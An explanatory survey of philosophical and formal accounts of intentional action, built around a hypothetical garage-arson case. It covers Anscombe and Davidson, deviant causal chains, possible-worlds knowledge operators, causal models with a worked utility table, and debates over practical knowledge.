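# Formal definitions of intentional action: how intention, causation and knowledge of means combine

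## What makes an action intentional, and which cases must a definition get right?

An action is intentional when the agent does it on purpose, rather than doing it by accident or merely undergoing it. Criminal courts depend on this distinction, since whether a killing is murder or manslaughter can depend on what the killer intended. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about what makes an action intentional. On one widely held view, an intention causes the act, and the agent knows that the act is a means to some further end. Logicians and computer scientists have turned parts of this view into exact definitions, some in logics of knowledge and choice, others in mathematical models of cause and effect. A few of them now apply their definitions to software.

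### The garage case

A convenient test case comes from *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024). Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob knows it will, but he has nothing against Alice and gains nothing from her loss. The insurance money is his end. The burning of the garage is his means, the intermediate outcome through which he expects to reach that end. The loss of the car is a side-effect, a consequence that is neither end nor means, whether or not the agent foresaw it.

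Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, takes a similar legal case from the Law Commission, the body that reviews English law. Someone places a bomb on an aircraft to collect on the insurance. He does not aim at the passengers' deaths, but he is virtually certain that they will die if it explodes. He has direct intent towards the outcome he aims at and oblique intent towards the deaths. The American Model Penal Code draws a similar line between acting "purposely", where the result is the agent's "conscious object", and acting "knowingly", where the agent is aware that the result is practically certain. Direct intent also covers the means to an aim. Ashton cites a 1960 English case in which a man bribed a mayor to expose corruption. The court held that he had intended to corrupt a public official, whatever his ultimate aim. By the same reasoning, Bob directly intends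 the burning of the garage, even if he is sorry to lose it.

Four altered versions of the story make trouble elsewhere. In all of them the garage burns and the insurer pays.

- *Nerves.* Bob stands in the garage holding a lit match, meaning to drop it. The thought of his plan so unnerves him that he loses his grip, and the match falls.
- *Lightning.* Bob drops the match as planned, but before his fire can burn the garage, lightning does.
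- *Passer-by.* Bob's match fails to set the garage alight. It does startle a passer-by, who knocks over some petrol, and the petrol ignites.
- *Other reason.* Bob burns the garage to clear the ground, unaware that his insurance covers it. He has, however, long intended to get money out of the insurer.

### Three senses of "intention"

The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe began *Intention* (1957) with three kinds of statement about intention. On Monday Bob may intend to burn the garage on Friday, which is an intention for the future. On Friday he drops the match with the intention of collecting the insurance, which is the intention-with-which he acts. He also burns the garage intentionally, which describes what he does.

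The three do not always occur together. Bob might plan the fire on Monday and never buy matches. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) gives the example of someone who intends to write a book review but has not yet opened the book. People also wave an arm intentionally without having planned it. For this reason, many philosophers follow John Searle in distinguishing a prospective intention from an "intention in action", which an agent has while acting and need not have had beforehand. Anscombe noticed that people also do things intentionally "for no particular reason", in which case they act with no further end.

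Philosophers disagree about which sense is basic. In *Essays on Actions and Events*, Donald Davidson (2001) recounts how he changed his mind. In 1963 he took acting with an intention to be basic. If James goes to church with the intention of pleasing his mother, Davidson argued, the phrase "the intention with which" only helps describe his going more fully and doesn't refer to any state of James. This account did not fit cases where someone intends to act but hasn't yet begun. By the late 1970s Davidson had concluded that intending was basic and that the other two senses depend on it. Most later philosophers agree with him and treat intention as a state of mind. Some of Anscombe's followers still disagree, holding that someone who intends to do something is already on the way to doing it, however little they have done so far.

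The dispute matters for defining intentional action because a definition on which an intention causes an act requires the intention to be something that can be a cause. It also explains why formal papers can use "intention" to mean different things. Ward and colleagues define only the intention-with-which, and explicitly distinguish it from intentional action and from intention for the future.

### One act under several descriptions

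In Davidson's best-known example, a man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler that he is home. Davidson counts this as one action with four descriptions. The man's wish to have the light on explains the action when it is described as flipping the switch, but not when it is described as alerting the prowler. So an action is intentional only under some description. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with Oedipus, who in a single blow intentionally strikes a man and unintentionally strikes his father.

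Anscombe proposed a way to find the relevant descriptions. An action is intentional, she argued, when a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies to it. The question does not apply if the agent answers, "I did not know I was doing that." In her example, a man at a pump is moving his arm up and down. Asked why, he can answer that he is pumping water, and asked why he is doing that, he can answer that he is replenishing the house's water supply. Each answer describes the same action more broadly and gives an intention with which he does what was previously described.

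The same questions apply to Bob. He drops the match to burn the garage, and burns the garage to collect the insurance. "Destroying Alice's car" is not in that series, although it also describes what he does. If the fire also wakes a neighbour's dog that Bob had never heard of, he can say "I did not know I was doing that" about waking the dog, but not about destroying the car. The car is therefore a harder case than the light switch, where not knowing about the prowler was enough to make alerting him unintentional.

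A definition therefore has to apply to an agent, an act and a description or outcome together, because "Bob acted intentionally" leaves open what he did intentionally.

### The candidate definition

The widely held view, spelled out, has four clauses. An agent intentionally brings about an end by an act when

1. the agent intends the end (the intention clause),
2. that intention causes the act (the cause clause),
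3. the agent knows the act to be a means to the end (the knowledge clause), and
4. the end comes about through the act (the success clause).

The intention and cause clauses belong to the causal theory of action, probably the most widely accepted theory in the field. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* calls the "standard story", a desire for an end and a belief about the means together cause an intention, which causes the agent's body to move. The knowledge clause owes more to Anscombe, who held that agents have practical knowledge of their intentional actions, which they do not get by observing themselves.

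Ordinary speakers seem to require more than the candidate definition does. Bertram Malle and Joshua Knobe ran experiments in 1997 on what people count as intentional, and *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems* (2022) reports two of their findings. People expect an intentional agent to be aware of fulfilling the intention through the action, which is close to the knowledge clause. They also expect skill, the ability to follow through reliably, which the candidate doesn't require. Legal opinion gives a reason for leaving skill out. Ashton describes an assassin who fires from so far away that he knows he will probably miss. If he hits, he should still count as having directly intended to shoot his victim, since otherwise people could attempt long shots with impunity.

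The definition is limited to acts done for an end, so it excludes idle finger-drumming. Its success clause concerns whether the person brings about the end, but the intention can exist without success. If the insurer turns Bob down, he has still burned the garage with the intention of collecting. English law on attempts works on this basis, so a court can convict someone who intended a crime and went beyond mere preparation, even where the facts made the crime impossible.

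*Nerves* tests the cause clause. Bob intends to get the money, his intention leads to the fall of the match, he knows that a lit match in the garage will get him the money, and it does. Philosophers call such a route from intention to movement a deviant causal chain. The case is difficult partly because "act" in the clause has two readings. Philosophers with modest aims take it for granted that Bob drops the match, and look for what makes the dropping intentional. More ambitious ones start with only a hand that opens and a match that falls, so they also need the clause to help explain what makes these events an action.

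Two cases test the success clause. In *lightning*, Bob's intention is accidentally satisfied, meaning that its content comes true but not through his carrying it out. A milder example is a person who intends to skip breakfast and does so by forgetting about it. In *passer-by*, an unbroken causal path leads from Bob's match to the insurer's cheque, but it is not the path he had in mind, so whether the case meets the clause depends on how strictly we read "through".

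*Other reason* tests the knowledge clause, because Bob does not know that the fire will bring him money. It also tests the cause clause, because his old intention towards the insurer played no part in his lighting the match. Anyone who uses this case to argue that knowledge is necessary therefore has to show that the missing causal link is not what makes the outcome unintentional.

Finally, the case of Alice's car tests the intention clause. If "the car burns" is substituted for the end, it comes about through Bob's act, and he knew that it would. If he still does not destroy the car intentionally, this must be because he does not intend its destruction. A definition then needs an account of intending on which people can fail to intend what they know they will cause.

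### Possible worlds and an operator for knowledge

Logicians use possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might be, to make the knowledge clause exact. The method goes back to Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) gives the rule that Kφ, read "the agent knows that φ", is true in a world w exactly when φ is true in every world compatible with what the agent knows in w.

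Two facts are enough for an example. Let p be "Bob's policy covers the garage" and q be "Alice's car is close enough to burn". Each can be true or false, so there are four worlds. In the original story Bob knows both facts, and only the world with p and q is compatible with his knowledge. In *other reason*, suppose that he can see the car but has no information about the policy. Two worlds are then compatible with what he knows:

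- p and q are both true;
- p is false and q is true.

Since q holds in both, Kq is true. Since p holds in only one of them, Kp and K(not p) are both false, so Bob does not know whether the policy covers the garage.

The actual world is always compatible with what the agent knows, so whatever an agent knows is true. Belief needs a separate operator, B, without that guarantee, because Bob might be convinced that his policy had lapsed and be wrong. The standard model does not distinguish between Bob wondering about the policy and Bob never having thought of insurance, because it starts from a fixed set of facts and treats the agent as ignorant of some of them.

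In this sense of knowledge, an agent who knows p and knows that p implies q also knows q. Suppose Bob knows that the garage will burn, and that if the garage burns, the car burns. Both hold in every compatible world, so the car burns in all of those worlds, and Bob therefore knows that it will burn. This is a tolerable idealisation of knowledge, but an intention operator with the same property would imply that Bob intends to destroy the car.

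Worlds and K are not yet enough to express knowledge of a *means*. To call dropping the match a means to payment is to compare what happens if Bob drops it with what would happen if he did not. The formula K(if Bob drops the match, the insurer pays) does not make this comparison when "if" has the logician's sense, in which a conditional is false only when its first part is true and its second part false. Suppose Bob knows that the insurer will pay tonight whatever he does. Then payment occurs in every world compatible with his knowledge, so the conditional holds in all of them and the formula is true, although dropping the match is not a means to payment.

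### Causal models and interventions

Causal models provide that comparison. Each model has a set of variables and, for each variable that depends on others, an equation that sets its value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of a gas grill. The flame equals the gas level (0 to 3) times the igniter (1 if someone presses it, 0 if not). How well the meat cooks equals the flame times the meat variable (1 if there is meat on the grill, 0 if not). With the gas at 3, the igniter pressed and the meat on, the flame is 3 and the meat is well done.

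An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a chosen value and leaves every other equation unchanged. It can therefore change the variable's effects but not its causes. For example, setting the flame to 1 gives rare meat but leaves the gas level at 3.

A model is usually written as a signature paired with a set of equations. The signature lists the background variables, whose values come from outside the model, the remaining variables, and the possible values of each. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) and *Unintended Consequences* (2026) both use this format. They consider only acyclic models, where no variable depends on itself through other variables. A setting assigns a value to every background variable. In an acyclic model, the setting and the agent's choice together determine exactly one value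 for every variable.

For the garage, Ward and colleagues draw a graph with Bob's decision, the insurance, the car and his utility, a number that measures how good the result is for him. A slightly fuller version, with a separate variable for the garage and with illustrative numbers, makes the means visible. Let D be 1 if the lit match drops and 0 if not, G be 1 if the garage burns, I be 1 if the insurer pays, and C be 1 if Alice's car burns. The equations are

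- G = D
- I = G
- C = G
- U = 100·I − 30·G − 5·C

Bob assigns a utility of 100 to the payout, −30 to losing the garage and −5 to the loss of Alice's car. His total utility is the sum of these, as in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples. The equations then determine the outcome of each choice, with or without an intervention.

| Choice and intervention | G | I | C | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 65 |
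| D = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D = 0, with I set to 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 100 |
| D = 0, with C set to 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −5 |
| D = 0, with G set to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 65 |

Bob prefers 65 to 0, so he drops the match. The row in which I is set to 1 shows how an intervention differs from evidence. Someone who learns that the insurer has paid can infer that the garage burned. But if I is set to 1 directly, as when the insurer pays through a clerical error, Bob gets his 100 and the garage is still standing.

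The model can represent either the world as it is or the world as Bob believes it to be. In *other reason* these differ, because the true equations contain the link from G to I and the equations Bob believes do not.

Real agents are seldom sure how things will turn out, so we replace utility with expected utility, which is the sum of each possible result's utility multiplied by its probability. To model Bob's uncertainty, we can add a background variable P, with two settings, 1 if the insurer accepts the claim and 0 if it refuses, and change the insurance equation to I = G × P. If Bob gives acceptance a probability of r, dropping the match has a utility of 65 with probability r and −35 with probability 1 − r, so its expected utility is 100r − 35. Keeping the match in his pocket has a utility of 0. Ward and colleagues and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner both assume that agents maximise expected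 utility, in which case Bob will burn the garage whenever r is above 0.35.

The two tools describe Bob differently at, say, r = 0.5. The settings he considers possible serve as possible worlds, but each now has a weight. His expected utility is 15, so he drops the match, and the money is all he can gain in the model. But the insurer refuses in one of the worlds compatible with what he knows, so by the definition of K, he does not know that the match will get him the money.

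## Why must the intention cause the act, and when is causing it not enough?

In another version of the garage story, Bob wants both the insurance money and cleared ground for a vegetable plot. He knows that a fire will give him both, and he drops the match. He may still have done it only for the money. In *other reason*, Bob's ignorance of the policy could explain why he did not act to get the money. Here he knows that the fire serves both ends, so his knowledge doesn't determine which of them he acted for.

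### Davidson's argument

Davidson built his 1963 essay "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" on this kind of case. The argument has five steps.

1. Someone who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude towards acts of some kind (a want, a sense of duty, a passing urge) and believes that this act is of that kind. Davidson calls the pair a primary reason.
2. A person can have such a pair and perform the act it recommends, and yet not act for that reason.
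3. So to say that he acted *because* he had the reason adds something to saying that he had the reason and acted.
4. The relation of cause and effect would supply what is missing, and nobody has described another relation that does.
5. The primary reason is therefore a cause of the act.

Davidson's argument depends mostly on the fourth step, which he offers only "failing a satisfactory alternative". His opponents thought they had an alternative, which was that a reason explains an act by showing its point. For example, we understand why a driver raised his arm when we learn that he was signalling a turn. Davidson agreed that reasons do this. But a driver may have reason to signal, know that raising his arm is the signal, and yet raise it at that moment to wave to a friend. We therefore can't tell which reason he acted on just from the fact that the act fits his reasons.

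*Reasons, actions, and the will* recounts that in 1963 many philosophers were convinced that reasons could not be causes. A. I. Melden argued that a cause must be logically distinct from its effect, and that wanting or intending to signal fails this test because nobody signals intentionally without it. Davidson replied that this confuses events with descriptions of them. If A caused B, then A and B are two events, even though "the cause of B caused B" is a truism. Another objection was that causes require laws, and there is no law that people who want money burn garages. Davidson accepted that some law must cover each case of causation, but not that it must use our everyday terms. If a hurricane reported in Tuesday's *Times* caused a catastrophe reported in Wednesday's *Tribune*, no one would look for a law about events reported on those pages.

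The causal reading also allows for people who are mistaken about their own motives. Davidson imagines someone who believes he is poisoning Charles to save him pain, but also wants Charles out of the way. He may be wrong about which motive made him do it. If his motives merely accompanied the act, it would be hard to say what he was wrong about.

Some philosophers still think they can meet the challenge without causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by Guido Löhrer and Scott Sehon on which the difference lies in what the agent would have done in other circumstances. If Mary would not have eaten the asparagus had it been unhealthy, but would have eaten it even if it had been tasteless, she ate it for her health. On their view, these facts depend on the purposive structure of her action, not on causal relations. The test gives the wrong answer when the agent has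 a second motive that would have been enough without the first. Suppose Bob burned the garage for the insurance money, but would have burned it for the vegetable plot if he had had no insurance. The test then wrongly implies that he did not burn it for the money. Simple counterfactual accounts of causation have trouble with the same case, so it does not show that the relation between reason and action is causal. But it does show that the counterfactuals don't fully explain that relation.

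Davidson's argument was about wants and beliefs, but it takes only a short step to extend it to intentions, which the cause clause concerns. I may want clean teeth and believe that a dentist would clean them, and still not go until I intend to. Similarly, someone can have an intention and do what they intended without acting on that intention. Bob might intend to burn down the garage on Friday but burn it down on Thursday with a forgotten cigarette, in which case his intention played no part in the fire.

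### Where the chain goes wrong

Davidson first hoped to state sufficient conditions for intentional action in causal terms, but by 1973 he had given up. His best-known reason is the case of a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. This want and this belief so unnerve him that his grip loosens. They give him a reason to let go and cause him to let go, but he does not let go intentionally.

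*Nerves* is the same case set in a garage, and the literature contains several more. In Pears's example, from *The Appropiate Causation of Intentional Basic Actions*, a resentful servant wants to smash a vase, becomes nervous at the thought and drops it. Replacing the want and belief with an intention doesn't rule out such cases. Keil points out in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?* that the climber could form the intention to let go at once, and only then lose control of his hands.

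Other chains go wrong later. *Deviant causal chains and causal processes* (2005) retells a story that Roderick Chisholm published in 1966. A man wants to kill his uncle to inherit a fortune. The desire agitates him so badly that his car swerves and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. In this version the chain already goes wrong when agitation causes the swerve, but the case differs from the climber's because it also depends on a later coincidence, that the pedestrian is the uncle. In Daniel Bennett's example, the chain goes wrong only at the later stage. A gunman shoots at his victim and misses by a wide margin, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death.

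Keil follows John Bishop in calling the climber's case *basic* deviance and the gunman's *non-basic*. A basic action, such as opening a hand, is one that the agent does not perform by doing something else. In basic deviance the causal chain goes wrong between the agent's state of mind and the basic action, and in non-basic deviance it goes wrong between that action and its further effects. Non-basic deviance can occur inside the agent's body, provided that it comes after the basic action. Ralf Stoecker imagines a man who injects himself with a useless remedy for nausea and hurts himself so badly with the needle that the pain makes him vomit, which cures him.

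The gunman intentionally pulled the trigger and shot at his victim, so the only question is whether he also *killed* him intentionally. The climber did nothing intentionally and so, on Davidson's view of action, did not act at all. Non-basic deviance is therefore a problem about which results of an action are intentional, while basic deviance is also a problem for any causal definition of action.

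### Matching the plan

David Armstrong proposed that an intentional killing must at least roughly follow the killer's plan. The gunman had reasoned that the trigger would fire the gun, the gun would send off the bullet, and the bullet would kill. The pigs were not part of that plan, so by this test he did not kill intentionally. In Jerome Shaffer's version, someone who reaches an end intentionally must also bring about the means intentionally, which the nephew did not do. Both proposals give the expected answer in *passer-by*, because the startled stranger and the can of petrol were not part of anyone's plan.

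Read strictly, though, the test rules out too much. Pears describes a gunner whose shells drift to the right in flight. His gunsight corrects for the drift, but he doesn't know this. He wrongly thinks that the barrel points straight at the target and that the shell flies straight to it. He hits the target, and nobody would deny that he hits it intentionally. Keil adds that events always depart a little from what we expect, and that most plans are too sketchy to include the step that went differently.

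Pears replies that we should also ask whether the route to the goal was reliable. The gunner's was, because the two errors cancel every time. But reliability isn't strictly necessary either. In another of Pears's examples, a gunman tries to hit an enemy behind a rock with a ricochet and succeeds against long odds. Pears thinks the gunman killed his enemy intentionally, though we should add that he was lucky. So a reliable route can make up for a mismatch with the plan, and following the plan can largely make up for an unreliable route. When the route is unreliable and also departs from the plan, as when the noise of the shot gives the victim a fatal heart attack, Pears is unsure whether to deny that the killing was intentional or only to qualify it. This seems to be roughly how people judge non-basic cases, and it suggests that the line between intentional and unintentional action is vague.

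None of this solves the climber case. A plan specifies what to do with the hand but not what the nerves and muscles should do, so the causal route to the hand can neither match the plan nor depart from it. The remaining repairs are all attempts to constrain this route, which Pears calls "the vestibule of agency".

### Nearness and self-reference

Alfred Mele suggested in 1992 that forming an intention must be the *proximate* cause of the act, with nothing in between, so as to leave no room for anything to go wrong. In the climber's case, something does come between. According to Magill's *Actions, Intentions, and Awareness and Causal Deviancy*, the immediate cause in such examples is the agent's awareness.

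But motor signals and muscle contractions come between any intention and any bodily movement. A defender of the proximity condition can answer that an action begins in the brain, when it sends the signal, and that the intention need only be next to this beginning. The condition then does not restrict what happens between the signal and the movement. In a case from Pears, a gunman has not noticed that an accident has severed the nerve to his trigger finger. He tries to fire. The impulse from his brain attracts a flash of lightning, which sends a current down the far end of the nerve, and the finger squeezes. Pears finds a strong case for saying that the gunman did not move his finger intentionally, even though his intention was next to the start of the process. The proximity condition excludes the nervousness case but not the lightning case, so another condition is needed.

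John Searle, in *Intentionality* (1983), put the causal requirement into what the agent intends. On his account, the full content of Bob's intention is that his hand opens because of this very intention. This works well for intentions that are satisfied by accident. Someone who intends to skip breakfast, but skips it only because they forget about it, has not carried out the intention, because the intention did not cause them to skip it.

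The climber's intention, however, did cause his hand to open. Searle answers by distinguishing a prior intention from an intention in action. The prior intention represents the whole action, including its intention in action, and the unnerved climber never has an intention in action. But the gunman in the lightning does have one, since he is trying to squeeze the trigger, and his trying causes the squeeze. To exclude such flukes, Searle also required the causation to show a regularity that an agent could plan on. This requirement, rather than the intention's self-reference, excludes the lightning case.

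### Sensitivity and guidance

Christopher Peacocke and Bishop asked instead how the movement depends on the content of the intention. The match should fall on the left if Bob intends to drop it there, and on the right if he intends that. In *nerves* it would have fallen in the same place either way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the same test to the climber. He would not have opened his hands differently if the rope had been stickier, and he would not have held on if he had noticed a safety latch at his hips. Requiring the movement to depend on the intention's content explains why a movement caused by nervousness is not intentional. The requirement compares actual and possible cases, and this comparison can be stated exactly in a causal model.

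Its hardest counterexample involves a second person. Suppose a physiologist watches the impulses in a patient's severed nerve and reproduces each one beyond the cut, so that the patient's finger follows his intentions as closely as anyone's does. Pears denies that moving the finger is the patient's own basic action, although he would allow that it was if a prosthetic device bridged the gap. His reasons are that the physiologist's apparatus is not regularly attached to the patient and that it works only through the physiologist's agency.

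A defender of sensitivity can accept this verdict and exclude causal chains that run through another person's decisions. The exclusion creates little difficulty for someone who takes action for granted and only wants to know which actions are intentional. It is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to define action itself in causal terms, because the definition now mentions someone else's actions. The defender might do better to dispute the verdict. If the physiologist never fails and never uses his own judgement, it is hard to see why his involvement should destroy the patient's agency when a device doing exactly the same thing would preserve it.

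Damaged nerves raise the opposite problem, because an intentional act can seem to fail the condition. Pears points out that someone whose motor nerves were almost gone would seldom manage to clench his fist, but would do it intentionally when he succeeded. If he had intended a different movement, most likely nothing would have happened. He meets the condition only if it concerns the *type* of route from intention to movement, and not how well that route works in him. This raises the question of how broadly to define the type.

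Harry Frankfurt thought that all such proposals mistakenly concentrate on what happens before the movement. For him, the agent must guide the movement while it is happening. A driver coasting downhill may be content with his speed and direction and never touch the controls, but the car is under his guidance because he is ready to intervene. Kieran Setiya adds guidance to a causal account, so that the agent's desire must cause the behaviour and continue to guide it towards the desire's object. The climber's case fails this condition because nothing guides the climber's fingers once they begin to slip.

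Frankfurt saw that guidance alone is not enough. When the light fades, a mechanism in the body guides the widening of a person's pupils, but the person does not. Requiring the *agent* to do the guiding uses the notion we want to explain. Setiya's formulation avoids this circularity by having the desire guide the movement. But guiding is itself a causal process, so we can still ask whether it happens in the right way. The physiologist's patient also has a desire that guides his finger from start to finish.

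In his later treatment of guidance, Mele describes agents who can act only when an intention to do something now triggers motor signals to the right muscles. Any outside interference with the normal processes of guidance shuts down their motor control. An unnerved climber of this kind could not drop his partner by a deviant causal route, so he is not a counterexample. Keil reports Mele's admission that he simply stipulated such agents and that it remains open whether human beings are like them. More recent work looks for the fault in actual control, for example in a lack of attention or a failure at the level of fine-grained motor intentions.

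Alvin Goldman had gone further in 1970, arguing that it was not a philosopher's job to say how wants and beliefs normally produce action, since the answer needs neurophysiology. Pears objected that people can see what is wrong with the nervous servant without knowing any neurophysiology. Keil objects that the distinction between normal and deviant causal chains does not exist in nature. He compares deviant chains to the side effects of a medicine, which differ from its main effect only in being unwanted. This seems too quick as an argument against Mele, because a physiologist could find a loss of motor control. It is fairer against Goldman, because a physiologist who can describe every route from brain to hand still needs to be told which of them we count as acting.

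Davidson thought that a complete list of causal conditions would amount to a law that whenever they hold, a person acts intentionally, and he did not believe that there were any strict laws in terms of beliefs and desires. So he kept the phrase "in the right way" and declined to explain it, a choice Keil defends. This concedes less than it seems to, since Davidson's 1963 argument showed only that causation is necessary. But anyone who wants a definition that decides cases, as the logicians and computer scientists do, has to explain what the right way is.

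### Is it an accident that we do what we intend?

Whether an agent acts intentionally or only gets lucky is an old question. Hanser's *Intention and Accident* (2000) refers back to Aristotle's *Physics*, where a man goes to the market for some other purpose, happens to meet someone who owes him money, and collects the debt. He would have gone there to collect it had he known, but he collects it by chance, and no intention to collect it brought him there. The nephew's case is harder because his wish for his uncle's death does lead to the death, yet he still gets what he wished for by chance.

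When someone acts intentionally, it is no accident that he is doing what he intends to do. A theory of action has to explain this, and Horst (2015), in *Actions and accidents*, argues that the causal theory is, for systematic reasons, badly equipped to do so.

*Deviant Formal Causation* (Paul 2011), which credits Horst's then unpublished work, gives the diagnosis behind this criticism. A causal theory sets two conditions: the intention must cause what happens, and what happens must agree with the intention's content. Each can hold without the other, so one can construct a deviant chain by describing an intention that causes an involuntary response and making that response what the agent had in mind. In Mele's example, a philosopher intends to knock over his glass of water to distract his commentator, and the intention upsets him so much that his hand shakes and knocks it over. If the trouble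 arises because the two conditions are separate, adding a third will not remove it, since someone can always look for a case that meets all three by luck.

Horst instead treats an intention as a special sort of cause, one that would not be the cause it is if it did not represent its effect. We then don't need to add a separate requirement that the effect match the intention. The philosopher's intention makes his hand shake by upsetting him, as a sudden noise might, so it does not cause the shaking in the way that intentions cause actions.

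A causalist can answer that two separate things may agree without agreeing by accident. A thermostat's setting is separate from the room's temperature and affects it by ordinary causation. But it is no accident that both are at nineteen degrees, because the room would have been warmer or cooler had the dial been set differently, as the sensitivity condition requires. Paul adds that, for a causalist, an intention by its nature tends to bring about the act it represents and to guide the agent until the act is complete. So the causalist also holds that intentions are not just any causes that happen to have a content.

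Horst can argue that a tendency may be present without having produced this particular act. The climber's intention has the same tendency as everyone else's. But Horst must also say when an intention has worked as the special kind of cause and when it has merely upset someone. Unless he can do so without the words "in the right way", his account seems to describe the difference between acting and accident better than the causal theory does, without yet giving us a way to detect it.

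### Refusing the separate cause

Some of Anscombe's followers think that the mistake comes earlier, in looking for an event to which a cause must be added. Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what is left of my raising my arm if we subtract the arm's going up. The causal theory answers that what is left is an intention, which causes the movement. Anscombeans reject the subtraction. They think the agent's thought gives an intentional action a form of its own, roughly as the plan of a house makes a heap of bricks into a house. Philosophers call what gives a thing its form a *formal* cause, in contrast to an *efficient* cause, which starts or sustains a change.

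This view fits long actions well. When I make an omelette, I check what I need, buy milk, melt butter and break eggs, and each step is part of making the omelette because of what I am doing it for. It is hard to say where intending stops and doing starts. If Bob's trip to buy matches is already part of burning the garage, his intention does not come first and then cause the burning. The view also needs no extra condition to handle the climber's case. His hand opened, but he was not letting go in order to be rid of the weight, so what happened did not have the form of an action.

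The Anscombean view still faces Davidson's challenge in the case of Bob and his vegetable plot. An Anscombean can say that Bob's own answer to "Why are you burning the garage?" reveals the order of means and ends in what he is doing. But a person with two motives can answer sincerely and be wrong, as the poisoner of Charles may be. Something other than the person's answer must then determine which motive they acted on, and the causalist can say they acted on the one that caused the act.

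Paul argues that accounts based on formal causes also have a deviance problem, because what people do can fail to match the practical thought that is supposed to give their action its form. If the thought makes the action what it is, a mismatch is hard to describe. It is easier to describe in a causal theory, which separates what an intention brings about from what it represents. Setiya and J. David Velleman try to combine parts of both views. They accept Anscombe's idea that agents have a special knowledge of what they are doing, identify the intention with a belief-like state that can amount to such knowledge, and hold that this state is an efficient cause of the action.

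## Must the agent know that the act serves the end?

Setiya and Velleman take from Anscombe the idea that people who act intentionally know what they are doing. The knowledge clause of the candidate definition is instead about knowing that the act is a means to the end. Philosophers often conflate the two kinds of knowledge, but an agent can have either without the other. In *other reason*, Bob knows that he is burning the garage but not that the fire will bring him insurance money. Vekony, Mele and Rose (2020), in *Intentional action without knowledge*, describe the opposite case. A woman locks her front door, as she does every morning, while so absorbed in thoughts about her day that she is unaware of doing it. She knows that turning the key is a means to locking the door, but she doesn't seem to know that she is turning it.

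Some versions of Anscombe's claim cover both kinds of knowledge. Will Small holds that someone who acts intentionally, like Anscombe's man at the pump, knows what he is doing, why and how.

### Practical knowledge

Anscombe's claim is easy to accept for most everyday actions. It is hard to imagine someone intentionally sawing a plank with no idea that he is sawing it. An argument from reasons also supports the claim. Someone who acts for a reason knows why she is doing what she does, and she could not know why without knowing that she is doing it. She need not be thinking about it, just as people know their own names without thinking about them.

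Anscombe contrasted this practical knowledge with the "speculative" knowledge we get by finding out how things are. Someone opening a window doesn't watch his arms to find out what they are bringing about. Watching would not be enough anyway. Kneer points out in *Success and Knowledge in action* that a tapping foot looks the same whether its owner is following the music or sending coded messages to the tenant below. Anscombe also called practical knowledge "the cause of what it understands", which Richard Moran takes to mean a formal cause, not an efficient one.

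Anscombe's most puzzling example is writing "I am a fool" on a blackboard with her eyes shut. She says her knowledge would have been the same even if the chalk had failed and no words had appeared. But nobody can know something false. *Knowledge, Practical Knowledge, and Intentional Action* (Shepherd and Carter 2022) discusses Kim Frost's solution, which is that Anscombe is voicing an opponent who is only partly right. On this reading, a capacity stays the same when the chalk fails, just as salt stays soluble whether or not anyone puts it in water.

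Kneer raises a related problem about timing. When a swimmer is halfway to France, it may still be open whether she will get there, so it is unclear how she could know that she is swimming across the Channel. Some actions don't raise this problem, because a person can be crossing a street even if a car hits her before she reaches the other side. But Kneer thinks that someone who turns back after a few strokes was never swimming across the Channel. For such cases he borrows John MacFarlane's account of statements about the future. If Frank says on Monday that it will be sunny on Tuesday, his statement is not yet true or false. If Tuesday is sunny, we can then correctly say that it was true. Similarly, once the swimmer has landed, we can say that she knew what she was doing, provided she had good grounds for her belief. This explains how such knowledge is possible, but not why acting intentionally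 requires it.

### The carbon copier

Davidson thought that a person can act intentionally without knowing that the act serves the end. In his example, a man writes heavily on a page to produce ten legible carbon copies, with no confidence that he is succeeding. If he is in fact producing ten copies, Davidson says, he is certainly doing so intentionally. Davidson also imagines a man who writes a will to provide for his children but doubts until his death that it will succeed.

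Davidson kept a weaker claim, that an agent knows what he is doing under *some* description. The copier, for example, knows that he is pressing hard on the paper. This claim is little use for defining which outcomes are intentional, because we can't tell whether he makes the ten copies intentionally just from his knowing that he is pressing hard.

Several of Anscombe's defenders deny that he does. Michael Thompson compares the copier to someone buying a lottery ticket, and Small compares him to a slow, untrained runner attempting a four-minute mile. These comparisons seem unfair unless the copier's chances are that poor. Thompson also points out that the example is odd, because a copier would normally check the sheets and redo the faint ones until he had ten, knowing throughout that he was making ten copies. Kirley's *Intentional Action, Know-how, and Lucky Success* describes a recent defence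 of this kind, on which practical knowledge is a judgement about what is in progress. This defence deals well with a copier who can try again, but a copier who has only one attempt is still a problem for it.

Stathopoulos, in *Knowing Achievements*, argues that Davidson's example persuades us only because of a hidden argument about what he calls achievements. An achievement is something you can be doing only if you will end up having done it, such as winning a race or outliving an enemy.

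1. To know that you are making ten copies, you must know that you will end up having made them.
2. You can do anything intentionally without knowing that you will succeed.
3. So you can make ten copies intentionally without knowing that you are making them.

Stathopoulos thinks that Anscombe's defenders can reject either premise. They might say that nobody performs an achievement intentionally. On this view, a runner who wins a race intentionally took part in it but did not intentionally win. But killing someone also seems to be an achievement, and no court could accept that nobody kills intentionally. Alternatively, they might say that anyone who performs an achievement intentionally foresees success. Stathopoulos sees nothing incoherent in this, but Davidson's example gives us reason to doubt it.

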